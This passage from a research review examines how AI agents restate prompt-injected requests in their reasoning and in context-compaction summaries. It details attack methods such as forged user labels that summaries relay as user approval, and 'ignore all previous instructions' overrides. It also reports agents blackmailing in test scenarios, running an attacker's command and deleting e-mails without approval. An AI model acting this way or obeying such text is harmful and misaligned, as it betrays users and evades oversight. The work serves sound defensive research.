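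Whether a model detected a foreign passage was largely independent of whether it resisted it. In 25% of cases, the model resisted the planted reasoning but accepted it as its own when asked. In 11%, it identified the reasoning as foreign but had followed it anyway. A change of style made Anthropic's models more likely to spot the passage but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the passage opposed what the model normally preferred.

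This fits poorly with the second view, which expects style to determine how much authority a passage has. It also offers some hope for agents, since a model that consistently avoids sending out private files might resist a restated request without knowing where it came from. However, Anthropic's software does not let outsiders write in Claude's real reasoning trace, so Wang and colleagues put the planted reasoning in the visible reply, between tags that imitate a reasoning block.

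### Sentences the model would have written itself

A hand-written passage may also influence the model less than one it would have produced itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail somebody by threatening to expose an affair. They inserted sentences that might discourage the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns.

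The researchers wrote some sentences by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. They got the remaining sentences by resampling. They let the model continue from the chosen point many times, kept a sentence that happened to express the intended idea, and sampled the rest of the trace from there.

The first three kinds of sentence hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Yet hand-written sentences changed the plan in the next few lines 65% of the time, compared with 67% for resampled ones. The models seem to have frequently responded to a hand-written sentence and then drifted back to their earlier plan.

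The same sentence in the same place would have the same effect whether the model or a researcher wrote it, so any difference in effect must come from the wording and how well it fits the preceding text. Resampled sentences fit better, but they may also contain more than the intended idea. For example, a resampled sentence expressing doubt might already suggest another plan.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found one way fit could matter. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads probability more widely across possible next tokens. Five chat models all had lower entropy when reading their own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same questions. The gap was absent in the smallest models and largest in those with about 70 billion parameters. A model may therefore be less committed to a particular course after a foreign passage than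 after its own text. The study used ordinary replies, not reasoning traces, so the same may not hold for a restatement.

Hand-written text can be effective, as the planted rules about lists show. Those rules stated exactly what the answer should leave out, while the sentences in the blackmail scenario only gave reasons against a plan the model was already forming.

### From planted thoughts to restated requests

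Most planted thoughts also don't name a source. They are more like a paraphrase without attribution, or a new step in the plan, than a sentence such as "The report contains a request to forward the customer list." A restatement that names the report may not have the same effects.

Most of these experiments also compare a trace that contains the passage with one that doesn't, and the passage appears nowhere else. But when an agent restates the planted request, the original is still in the supplier's report, so the copy may add much less than a newly planted rule would. The original might also help the agent, which can look back to find where the request came from.

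Resampling offers a better test. A researcher could let the agent read the report, collect the different ways it naturally restates the request, and sample many continuations from each. Deleting a restatement would not be enough for the comparison, because the agent can write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling until an idea stays out of the rest of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence.

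Their other experiment comes closest to following an outside text through a trace. They gave a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a trace that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied increasingly long portions of that trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each.

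The more of the trace Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced which facts the model recalled and how often it reconsidered, and those choices kept affecting the answer after the hint was removed. They chose traces that had ended in the wrong answer, so their results don't show how common this is, but they do show that a text can affect the answer through the trace even if the model never restates it. In the supplier's report example, the planted request may still influence a trace that never mentions the customer list, so comparing that trace with one that does mention it would measure only part of the request's influence.

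## Whether the decision to obey is made on reading or while reasoning

A restatement can change what the agent does only if the outcome is still undecided when the agent writes it. If the agent forwards the customer list in every run once it has opened the supplier's report, whatever its trace contains, then restating the request has no effect. But if it forwards the list in only some runs, something it writes after opening the report determines whether it does, and the restatement may be part of that. Jia and colleagues developed their replay method to find out how far reading alone determines the outcome.

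### The read-time share

A state is the point in an episode where the agent first reads the injection. They rerun the agent from each state, usually eight times with thinking off and four times with it on, and record whether it obeys the injection at any later point. All runs from one state start with the same text, so any difference in their outcomes must come from what the agent writes afterwards.

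Each state *s* has a propensity *p(s)*, the probability that a run starting there ends in obedience. Jia and colleagues use these propensities to define the read-time share:

*V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)*

Here *ȳ* is the share of all runs that obey, and *ȳ(1 − ȳ)* is the variance of the outcomes when obeying counts as 1 and resisting as 0. The numerator is the part of this variance between states, and the rest is between runs of the same state.

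Suppose four states have propensities of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Half of all runs obey, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every propensity is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance between states is also 0.25. V is therefore 1, which means that knowing the state is enough to predict the outcome of every run.

Now suppose the propensities are 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Half of all runs still obey and the total variance is still 0.25, but each propensity is only 0.25 away from the average. The variance between states is therefore 0.0625, a quarter of the total, so V = 0.25. This agent has the same attack success rate as the first, whose decision was fully determined by the end of reading.

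Using only a few runs per state can inflate V. An agent that obeys half the time from every state has a true V of 0. But with four runs per state, it would by chance obey in all four runs from some states and in none from others, and an uncorrected calculation would give a V of about 0.25. Jia and colleagues correct for this.

A high V also doesn't prove that the trace has no effect. In the first example, the agent might restate the request in every run that starts from either of the two states where it obeys, but refuse if someone deleted the restatement. V would still be 1, because the restatement never varies. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) likewise point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a model given a harmful request may decide during its reasoning and still reach the same decision every time.

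### What thinking changes

Across 518 states from all four AgentDojo settings, Qwen3-8B's V fell from 0.91 with thinking off to 0.62 with thinking on, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.38. V also fell clearly, from 0.89 to 0.57, under AgentDojo's stricter definition of success. The share of states from which some runs obeyed and others resisted rose from 7% to 28%. V fell most on the travel tasks, from 0.90 to 0.35.

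Qwen3's developers recommend different sampling settings for thinking and non-thinking modes, which could have made the thinking runs more random. Jia and colleagues tested this by turning thinking off but keeping the thinking mode's sampling settings, and V hardly changed. They also found that thinking changes which situations are dangerous. The propensities of the same states correlated at 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed, but at 0.61 when thinking was switched on.

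These figures limit how strongly restating a request can go together with obeying it. Suppose the agent restates the request in half of its runs from every state. From a state with propensity *p*, the gap in obedience between runs with and without the restatement can be at most 2*p* or 2(1 − *p*), whichever is smaller, and this is never more than 4*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all states, the gap therefore cannot exceed

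*4(1 − V) ȳ(1 − ȳ)*

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B obeyed in 32% of runs. At that attack success rate, a V of 0.62 allows an average gap of up to 33 percentage points, while a V of 0.91 would allow only up to 8. There is no such limit if the agent always restates the request. The limit also applies to the observed gap, which may not be the effect of restating.

The wording of the attack matters too. AgentDojo's default attack presents the planted instruction as a message from the user. On the banking tasks, thinking lowered V by 0.25 under this attack, but only by 0.06, from 0.94 to 0.88, when the planted text was an explicit command to ignore all previous instructions. The smaller drop could be due to chance, although under the stricter definition of success it was 0.18 and clearly above zero. The agent wrote about the same amount of reasoning in both cases, so trace length does not explain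 the difference.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the default attack makes the agent weigh two requests because both seem to come from the user, while an open override gives it little to weigh. They have not tested this explanation experimentally. If it is right, a restatement could affect the decision most when the planted text sounds like a legitimate request.

### Different models, opposite effects on safety

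The other models show that moving the decision into the reasoning does not necessarily make an agent safer.

| Model and tasks | V, thinking off | V, thinking on | Attack success, off | Attack success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four settings | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% | 51% |
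| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking | 0.43 | 0.25 | 44% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Slack | 0.41 | 0.66 | 83% | 98% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% | 12% |

With thinking on, it was harder to predict at the moment of reading whether Qwen3-8B and NVIDIA's Nemotron would obey. Qwen3-8B obeyed less often, while Nemotron went from almost never obeying to obeying about half the time. Gemini also obeyed more often with thinking on. The direction of the effect differs even among Alibaba's models, since Deng and colleagues found that thinking made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable. Reasoning can therefore influence the decision without giving the agent the protection that the third view expects.

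Gemini's apparent rise in V on the Slack tasks means little because, with thinking on, Gemini obeyed the injection in nearly every run, leaving almost no variance to divide. The drop on the banking tasks is also uncertain, since its confidence interval just includes zero. Google does not provide Gemini's reasoning text, so nobody can check whether its traces restated the injection.

SmolLM3 had a V of 0.25 both with thinking on and with thinking off. With thinking off, it had no reasoning block that could change the outcome, yet runs from the same state often ended differently. So when the outcome is still open after reading, it can depend on chance as the model writes its tool calls, or on later steps. In one run, SmolLM3 wrote that the planted request was unrelated to its task, then made the transfer in its next call.

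Most of the agents in these tests also started from histories they had not written. The starting states came from Qwen3-8B episodes with thinking off, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which has no thinking switch and started from its own episodes. An agent that had been thinking since the start of the task would have had earlier reasoning to return to, which might change how much of the decision to obey is made on reading.

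### When the outcome settles within the trace

To follow the decision through the reasoning, Jia and colleagues turned to their cut traces, using only the states with mixed outcomes. If *q(f)* is the share of continuations that obey after a fraction *f* of the reasoning, the determined share is

*D(f) = sum of Var[q(f)] within each state / sum of p(s)(1 − p(s))*

This measures what share of the variance remaining after the agent reads the injection is explained by the partial trace. It starts at 0 and would reach 1 if all continuations of each partial trace ended the same way. The traces were cut only within the step in which the agent read the injection.

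For Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks, the determined share was 0.36 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.55 after 50% and 0.62 after 70%. Including what was already settled on reading, the share of all variance rose from 0.66 at the moment of reading to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87 at those three points. The results on Slack tasks were similar. In Qwen3-14B, the determined share rose only from 0.30 to 0.32 between 30% and 50% of the reasoning, then reached 0.66 by 70%.

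These are rough estimates. The banking figures for Qwen3-8B come from 33 states and 127 traces, and the confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.25 to 0.47. Still, a single early moment does not usually decide the outcome. When an agent restates the customer list request in its first few sentences, whether it will obey is often still largely undecided. Among monitors that read the partial traces, those built on weaker models missed many outcomes that the text had already settled, while stronger ones came closer to the theoretical limit.

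### Mentioning the request and obeying it

Jia and colleagues also found that, in the mixed banking states, most runs that obeyed the injection discussed it early in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. An early mention therefore shows that the agent has noticed the request, but not whether it will obey.

Runs that obey mention the request more often, so comparing runs that mention it with runs that don't would make mentioning it look harmful. Suppose half of all runs obey, and 80% of those mention the request early, compared with 45% of the runs that resist. The agent would then obey in 64% of the runs that mention the request early and 27% of the others, a gap of 37 percentage points. But the whole gap could come from differences in how closely the agent attended to the planted request, even if mentioning it had no effect.

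A model's activations can distinguish an injection from ordinary tool output even when the model goes on to obey the injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of eight open models just before each model began to write. On tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from the training data, the classifiers scored a random step that followed an injection higher than a random harmless step 93% to 98% of the time. They were at least 99% accurate on attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded.

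*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for unsafe medical requests. A second model translated Gemma-3-27B's activations into ordinary language. The translations described such requests as harmful while Gemma was still reading them, before it had decided whether to refuse.

An agent can also be likely to obey an injected request before its trace mentions it. In one banking task, the injection asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through one trace, the agent had searched for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, but it had not mentioned a password or any of the planted text. The original run and all four continuations from that point still changed the password.

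Jia and colleagues examined traces cut off 30% of the way through the reasoning. In these traces, the agent had already settled on obeying the injection, but two strong monitors had rated obedience unlikely. The agent had not yet mentioned the injection in 3 of 6 traces from banking tasks and 6 of 9 from Slack tasks. They selected these traces because the monitors had failed on them, so the proportions do not apply to obeying runs in general. Some agents may also have mentioned the request later, just before carrying it out.

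In these runs, a restatement cannot have settled the outcome. The planted text could still influence the trace without appearing in it, as the professor's hint did in the experiment by Macar and colleagues, where the word "Wait" was 30% less common in traces written with the hint. An injection could similarly make an agent less likely to stop and reconsider. These runs limit how much of an agent's obedience the restatement effect can explain, but the effect could still be large in runs that do restate the request.

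In a different banking trace, the agent's restatement of a planted instruction may have contributed to its decision to obey. Halfway through, the agent wrongly described the instruction, which was to change a scheduled payment, as a note from the user, and wavered between following it and doing the user's task. It sent the payment to the attacker in that run and in all the run's continuations. But the attacker had presented the text as coming from the user, so the agent may have accepted this claim while reading and only written it down afterwards.

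### When models decide to refuse harmful requests

Studies of refusal suggest that the decision may come much earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A linear probe on the activations at the first token of the trace could partly predict whether the model would eventually refuse, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that saw only the token itself did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations rather than the choice of opening word.

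Ri and colleagues also cut traces off after 20% of their length and sampled eight final responses from each shortened trace. For each set of eight, they calculated 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of responses that refuse. This value is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 in every model. It would be about 0.2 if 95% of the responses from each trace agreed.

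The banking results for injections are close to this on the same scale. After 30% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, 22% of the variance was still unresolved, which corresponds to a value of about 0.21. The determined share of 0.36 looks much lower because it excludes states where every run ended the same way, while Ri and colleagues included prompts that a model always refused or always answered.

The model also has to make a different judgement. It can recognise many harmful requests from their content, whoever makes them. But forwarding a customer list is an ordinary office task, and the agent's only reason to refuse is that the request came from the supplier's report. Working out who made a request may take more reasoning than recognising that it is dangerous.

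Written doubts did not always influence the refusal decision. Ri and colleagues found that 15% to 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final response. The rest almost always moved the response in the direction the text suggested. Likewise, an agent's remark that a planted request looks suspicious could decide the outcome in some runs and have no effect in most.

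Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five responses from each trace, then selected the prompts whose outcome depended heavily on which trace the model wrote. On these prompts, the first sentence of the trace often settled the outcome in an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, while the outcome settled more gradually in gpt-oss-20b. Ri and colleagues' early predictions also worked on gpt-oss-20b, but their wide mix of prompts included many that were easy to classify.

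*Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, a 2025 workshop version of the same work, identified a "caution" direction in the R1-Distill model's activations during reasoning. This direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it made the model comply more often. Changing the activations on the reasoning tokens alone was enough to control the final output. In the later version, removing refusal directions increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models without reasoning, and it typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

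Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) give further evidence in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the written trace carries part of the decision. They took 100 harmful requests that the same R1-Distill model always refused and pushed its activations towards compliance. The model complied with 39% when they kept its original trace and 94% when it wrote a new trace under the push. When they gave it the new trace without the push, it still complied with 48%. They did not test which sentences in the trace were responsible.

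### Predicting a decision before the model makes it

Deciding whether to call a tool is closer to deciding whether to obey an injection. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether two small reasoning models had chosen to call a tool before they began to reason. On two benchmarks, a probe predicted the choice with a score above 0.90 before the first reasoning token. Its predictions became less accurate early in the trace but recovered by the end, and the first and last predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's activations and it reversed its choice, the new trace often justified the reversal.

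*Why2Speak* (2026) found that a model trained to judge whether it should intervene decided later when it reasoned first. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision from the prompt almost perfectly. When it reasoned, the probe did little better than a text-only classifier for most of the trace, then improved sharply at the end. This resembles the fall in V when Qwen3 thinks, although the task did not involve injections.

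An early prediction can succeed even if the model has not yet committed itself. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that, in reasoning models with weak safety training, the refusal signal was strong through most of the trace but collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer. A probe may also detect what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option in its reasoning. Their probe identified the option the model was about to name 97% of the time but its final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. In another model on a different task, the final answer was easier to decode, so neither pattern is general. A probe that seems to detect an agent's decision to forward the customer list may only have detected that the agent is about to mention it.

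### Which part of the trace makes the difference

Resampling from a partial trace avoids this problem because it measures what the agent does. Runs from the same state differ only in what the agent has written since, so if their continuations consistently end differently, that writing must be the cause. Jia and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is more than a report of a decision the agent had already made when it read the quoted text.

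But the partial trace contains everything the agent has written up to the cut, which can be hundreds of tokens. For example, after opening the supplier's report, the agent might begin by writing half the time that the user wants every open item handled, and half the time that the user only wants a summary. In both cases, it then writes that the report asks for the customer list. If the agent always obeys in the first case and never in the second, the determined share is 1, even though the restatement is the same in both cases and only what the agent wrote about the user differs.

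Even if a restatement of the planted request appears only in runs where the agent obeys, it may be a result of the decision to obey rather than its cause. For example, the agent may first decide to handle every item in the report and then list the planted request among them. Jia and colleagues did not separate these possibilities or run a causal test of their explanation.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) test how much a single sentence of reasoning affects the final answer. They took a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's reasoning on mathematics problems, cut it off just before or just after a chosen sentence, and let the model continue 100 times from each point. Of the continuations without the original sentence, they used only those that replaced it with one of a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final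 answer more than calculations did.

Stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer at once gave a different ranking of which sentences mattered most. Calculations then seemed most important, because the model could not give the right answer until it had done them, even if an earlier plan had made them inevitable. If agents behave similarly, a sentence that adopts the planted request as a step in the plan should matter more than one that quotes it, and experimenters should let the agent finish reasoning before they record what it does.

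The nearest existing result on the wording of a restatement comes from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who took five opening sentences from the R1-Distill model's traces for one request about committing a crime and sampled 15 continuations from each. All five restated the request in similar words. The two that began by noting that someone was asking about the crime almost always led to refusal, with average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.07 out of 1. Two others, phrased as though the model itself wanted to work out how someone might commit the crime, scored 0.98 and 0.87.

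Because each sentence opened the trace, no earlier reasoning can explain the difference. The pattern fits the idea that a restatement does less harm when it attributes the request to the person who made it. However, the fifth sentence was also phrased as the model's own question and scored only 0.18, so attribution cannot fully explain the pattern. A second model trained on traces from the same teacher responded similarly, which suggests that both had learned to associate certain openings with refusal. Here, the request came from the user, whereas an agent with the supplier's report would have to attribute the request to a document and recognise that the document has no authority.

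## What is lost when an agent summarises what it has read

An agent on a long task eventually has to restate almost everything it has read, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When a session approaches this limit, the software that runs the agent, often called a harness, asks a model for a summary and continues from it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this process, called context compaction, in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and similar agents. The harness often keeps the full history in storage, but the model no longer receives it, and each new summary builds on the previous one. Summarising the full history again for every query would cost too much. For an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5, Tirmazi and colleagues put the price of one 100,000-token summary at $13, and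 writing it would take about 26 minutes.

Compaction goes further than restating a sentence in a trace because it removes the original from the context. Researchers can also use it to help isolate the effect of lost attribution, by keeping a claim the same and changing only what the surrounding text shows about its source.

### How a planted line becomes the user's instruction

Suppose the attacker claims in the supplier's report that the user has already approved sending the customer list to the outside address, and puts the harness's label for user messages in front of the claim. As long as the report is in the context as tool output, the agent can tell that the claim came from the report, and it may well refuse to send the list.

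Then the context fills up. Some harnesses flatten the conversation into plain text before summarising it, with a label such as "User" or "Tool result" before each message. This removes the real role tags, so the forged label looks like a genuine one. The summarising model is instructed to preserve what the user asked for, so it lists the approval among the user's wishes. The harness then replaces the history with this summary. When the user next tells the agent to carry on, the agent sees the approval with no record that it came from the report.

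Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested nine coding agents with a forged approval to run a command from an attacker's server. The test used each agent's own summarising prompt and way of passing on the conversation. Three frontier models wrote a total of 15 summaries per agent.

| How the summariser receives the conversation | Agents | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
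|---|---|---|
| Flattened into plain text | pi, opencode, Aider | 100% |
| Flattened into plain text | OpenHands | 93% |
| Flattened into plain text | Cline | 87% |
| As messages with typed roles | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% |

Despite the 0%, Codex's summaries often kept the planted approval, but they described it as something a document contained. Dabirsiaghi distinguishes a line that survives, meaning that its content appears somewhere in the summary, from a line that the summary credits to the user. In the supplier's report example, the line survives in both "the report claims that the user approved sending the list" and "the user approved sending the list", but only the second version gives it the user's authority. This is again the difference between mention and use, and a filter that only searches summaries for the planted words would miss it.

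The nine agents also have different summarising prompts, so the table alone does not prove that flattening is the cause. A test that kept the planted words and removed only the forged label gives stronger evidence. With pi's prompt, the share of summaries that credited the text to the user fell from 87% to 6%.

*Compaction Laundering* therefore disagrees with *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which lists the failure to track sources as a weakness of models. In role confusion, the model has the correct tag but gives more weight to style. When a conversation is flattened, the harness has already removed the correct tag, so even a model that always obeyed tags could be fooled.

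### From a false memory to an action

To find out whether agents act on such summaries, Dabirsiaghi ran the real pi program with a scripted user who asked for help with failing tests. The agent fetched a setup guide from a web page the attacker controlled. The guide contained the forged approval line in half of the runs but not in the other half.

After compaction, the agent ran the attacker's command in 3 of 6 runs with the forged line and 0 of 5 without it. A sixth run without the line is excluded because the agent had already run the command before compaction. With so few runs, all three executions would fall among the runs with the forged line about one time in eight even if the line had no effect.

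In one run, the agent inspected the attacker's script before compaction and declined to run it. The summary kept the agent's concerns, including that the script downloaded a program over an unencrypted connection, but added that the user had now approved the script. Two seconds after the user asked what was next, the agent ran the command. In the matching run without the forged line, it asked for approval.

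The user's next message also mattered. There were no executions in three runs when the user replied only "ok", but a mildly urgent request to finish that night led to executions even without the forged line.

Longer histories made execution less likely. In a staged version with a simpler agent, the command ran in 5 of 5 attempts when the history had about 26,000 tokens and in 2 of 5 when it had about 263,000. The summaries attributed the approval to the user every time. A genuine approval from the user produced the same results at both lengths, so the agent was not detecting the forgery. Dabirsiaghi suggests that summarising a longer history makes the approval less prominent.

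Two further experiments bear on the first and third views of restatement. In a long history, a single forged line led to execution in 2 of 5 runs when it was placed three quarters of the way through, and in 4 of 5 when it was placed at the end. Planting the line four times never led to execution. These results fit the argument about position but not the argument that repetition adds weight. But the summariser may have merged the four copies into one, so the acting agent would not have seen the repetition.

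The other experiment put a detailed refusal by the agent into every history. The command then ran in only 1 of 40 runs with forged text, even though most summaries of histories with a forged approval still attributed that approval to the user. Forged reasoning, which worked well for Ye and colleagues, failed in all 10 runs where the attacker used it alone. Some summaries included a note that nothing in the tool results supported it. This is good evidence that written objections can protect an agent if they survive compaction. The experiment had no matching group without the refusal, but the command ran in 2 of 5 attempts in an earlier test at the same length.

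Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security company that may benefit from attention to such flaws, but has published the code and data. All the execution tests used OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to write the summary in 10 of 18 attempts, which stopped the attack earlier.

### Whose message the summary becomes

Typed roles protect the summariser's input, but the summary also needs a role. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 recorded automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as a user message, even though Codex is among the agents that scored 0% in Dabirsiaghi's test.

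This placement affects safeguards that read the latest user message to decide what an agent may do. One, Progent, has a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted actions. On simulated banking tasks, Fei and colleagues found that a summary placed in the user message widened the permissions in 21 of 30 cases and added the attacker's account in 16. The same summary left the permissions unchanged in 28 cases when it was placed in a tool result, because Progent does not read tool results when it first writes the list.

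The agent's behaviour also depended on where the summary was placed. In another test, an agent made the attacker's transfer in 34 of 64 runs when the summary was a user message and in 5 of 64 when it was a tool result. The tool-result version also had markers around the summary and a warning to ignore instructions inside them, so the message role may not explain the whole difference.

Recent summarising models are good at flagging planted commands. Two of them did so in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged planted facts. In one scenario, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice in which the attacker had listed a different account as ordinary information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The permissions that GPT-4o derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of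 cases, and GPT-5.5's did so in 59%. Neither model ever allowed it when working from the user's own messages.

Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any safeguard can do if it has only the text:

*P(allow | genuine record) − P(allow | forged record) ≤ TV*

TV is the total variation distance between what the safeguard would read in the two cases. It is 0 if genuine and forged records look the same and 1 if they are always distinguishable. At 0, the safeguard must allow both equally often. A better summary can't help, because the missing information is who wrote the record. A false definition of a late delivery in the supplier's report would be hard to catch for the same reason.

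Permission lists are less likely to name the attacker's account when the summary contains a warning about it. Fei and colleagues took 150 summaries that included the account and inserted one sentence saying that it might be an injection. The share of lists that named the account fell from 61% to 39%. Nothing else in the summaries changed, so the sentence caused the drop. But when summaries described the account only as something from a tool result or a declined transfer, without a word such as "untrusted" or "suspicious", 42% of the lists still named it. An agent may therefore need to record both where a request came from and that it has no authority.

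### Losses that need no attacker

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied the same problem in systems where several models pass notes to one another. A planning model proposes an action and claims that somebody has authorised it. Other models shorten this note, and a monitor then approves or refuses the action. The shortened note may keep the claim but leave out that nobody has checked it.

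Hu wrote 40 requests that would be legitimate only with real authorisation, such as opening a network port for a partner company. Each monitor saw every request four times, each time with a different note: no claim of authorisation, a claim marked as unverified and attributed to the planner, the bare claim, and a claim marked as verified. The table gives average approval for five of the 11 monitors.

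| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three monitors treated a bare claim almost the same as a verified one. The last two approved nearly everything that came with a claim, so they could hardly become less cautious.

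The bare claim lacks both the word "unverified" and the name of the planner, so a further test separated their effects. Llama-3.1-8B approved 19% of the actions when the note said only that the requester had reported the authorisation, and 5% when it said "unverified". Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% and 16%. An explicit warning brought approval to zero in both models. Naming the source helped, but much less reliably than stating that the claim was unverified.

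Ordinary summarising removed the status completely in 10% to 13% of notes, and compressing notes for storage removed it in 36% to 90%. In a full chain with both steps, approval of the risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor.

Restoring the lost wording was easier than making the monitors cautious again. A better summariser kept some wording about verification in 98% of notes, up from 59%, yet approval stayed between 43% and 48%. Its summaries often stated the authorisation as the main point and moved the doubt to the end. Adding an "unverified" tag to the end of notes that had lost this wording lowered approval by only 15 to 27 percentage points. Placing the tag beside the claim seemed to work better, but Hu could compare the two positions on only four notes per monitor. Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation solved the problem for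 two models, made it worse for another, and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests.

More caution was not always better judgement, either. With the unverified mark in place, Qwen2.5-14B also refused every one of 16 harmless requests.

Compaction can also remove limits the user has set. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest e-mails to delete and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted e-mails without approval afterwards. The summary had omitted the user's limit in 28 of those 30. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such limits on average.

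Ordinary performance tests can miss this loss. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction barely changes the task scores of models with very long context windows, but summaries drop more of the user's rules as the number of compactions grows. In the example of the supplier's report, a summary could keep the planted request and omit the user's instruction never to send files outside the company.

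### Checking summaries against the user's messages

The harness still has the user's real messages when the summary comes back, so it can check what the summary attributes to the user. Dabirsiaghi built a program that compares each of these claims with the user's messages and with the untrusted text. If a claim is closer to the untrusted text, the program keeps it but no longer attributes it to the user.

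At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the planted claims that summaries had credited to the user, and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% but relabelled 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words was useless in practice, because good summaries paraphrase and so the program rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate claims.

Gemini CLI's prompt includes a rule against following injected instructions. When Dabirsiaghi applied this prompt to flattened conversations, the rule prevented only about 13% of the misattributions on a Claude model and 25% on a GPT model. A summariser can follow the rule and still record planted text under the wrong name, which is all the attack requires.

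The 77% may not hold against an attacker who knows about the check and imitates the user's wording. The figure for legitimate claims comes from only four clean sessions. The check also covers only what a summary attributes to the user, so it would not catch a false account number that the summary correctly credits to a notice. Dabirsiaghi's simplest proposal is to alter any role labels inside tool output before flattening, so they no longer look real. The 6% result without a forged label suggests this would stop most of these attacks.

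### From summaries to reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is like a flattened conversation in that only the agent's words separate the user's wishes from the instructions in the report. In Jia and colleagues' banking trace, for example, the agent called a planted instruction a note from the user, and no label inside the trace contradicted this. Hu's results on wording probably also apply, so writing "the report asks for the customer list, and the user has not approved this" should protect an agent better than writing the first half alone.

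The effects measured on summaries may overstate what a restatement in a reasoning trace would do. An agent that is still reasoning can look back at the supplier's report, but after compaction it can't. A summary may also return as a user message, with the authority to give instructions, whereas a trace stays the model's own text, which OpenAI ranks below the user's. Quoted text can therefore gain more authority from being summarised than from being restated in a trace.

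The two kinds of restatement can also occur in sequence, because the text that pi passes to its summariser includes the agent's earlier reasoning. A careless paraphrase that would otherwise have disappeared with the trace could enter the summary and come back attributed to the user. A clearly worded refusal could last just as long. Dabirsiaghi did not vary whether the trace restated the forged line, so it is unclear how often a paraphrase gets into the summary this way.

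## Defences that make the model name its sources as it reasons

To keep a model from losing track of where its instructions came from, developers can make it write down, as it reasons, which instructions it intends to follow or the source of each one. This record might make the model more careful, and a program outside the model can check it. The two benefits need separate evidence, because a model can write an accurate record and still obey the attacker.

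### Writing guidance into the trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) introduced the technique behind several of these defences. When a chosen marker appears in the trace, such as the one that opens the reasoning, the software inserts a sentence there and the model continues from it. The technique requires no training and is the same operation as planting a thought, except that a developer uses it to guide the model.

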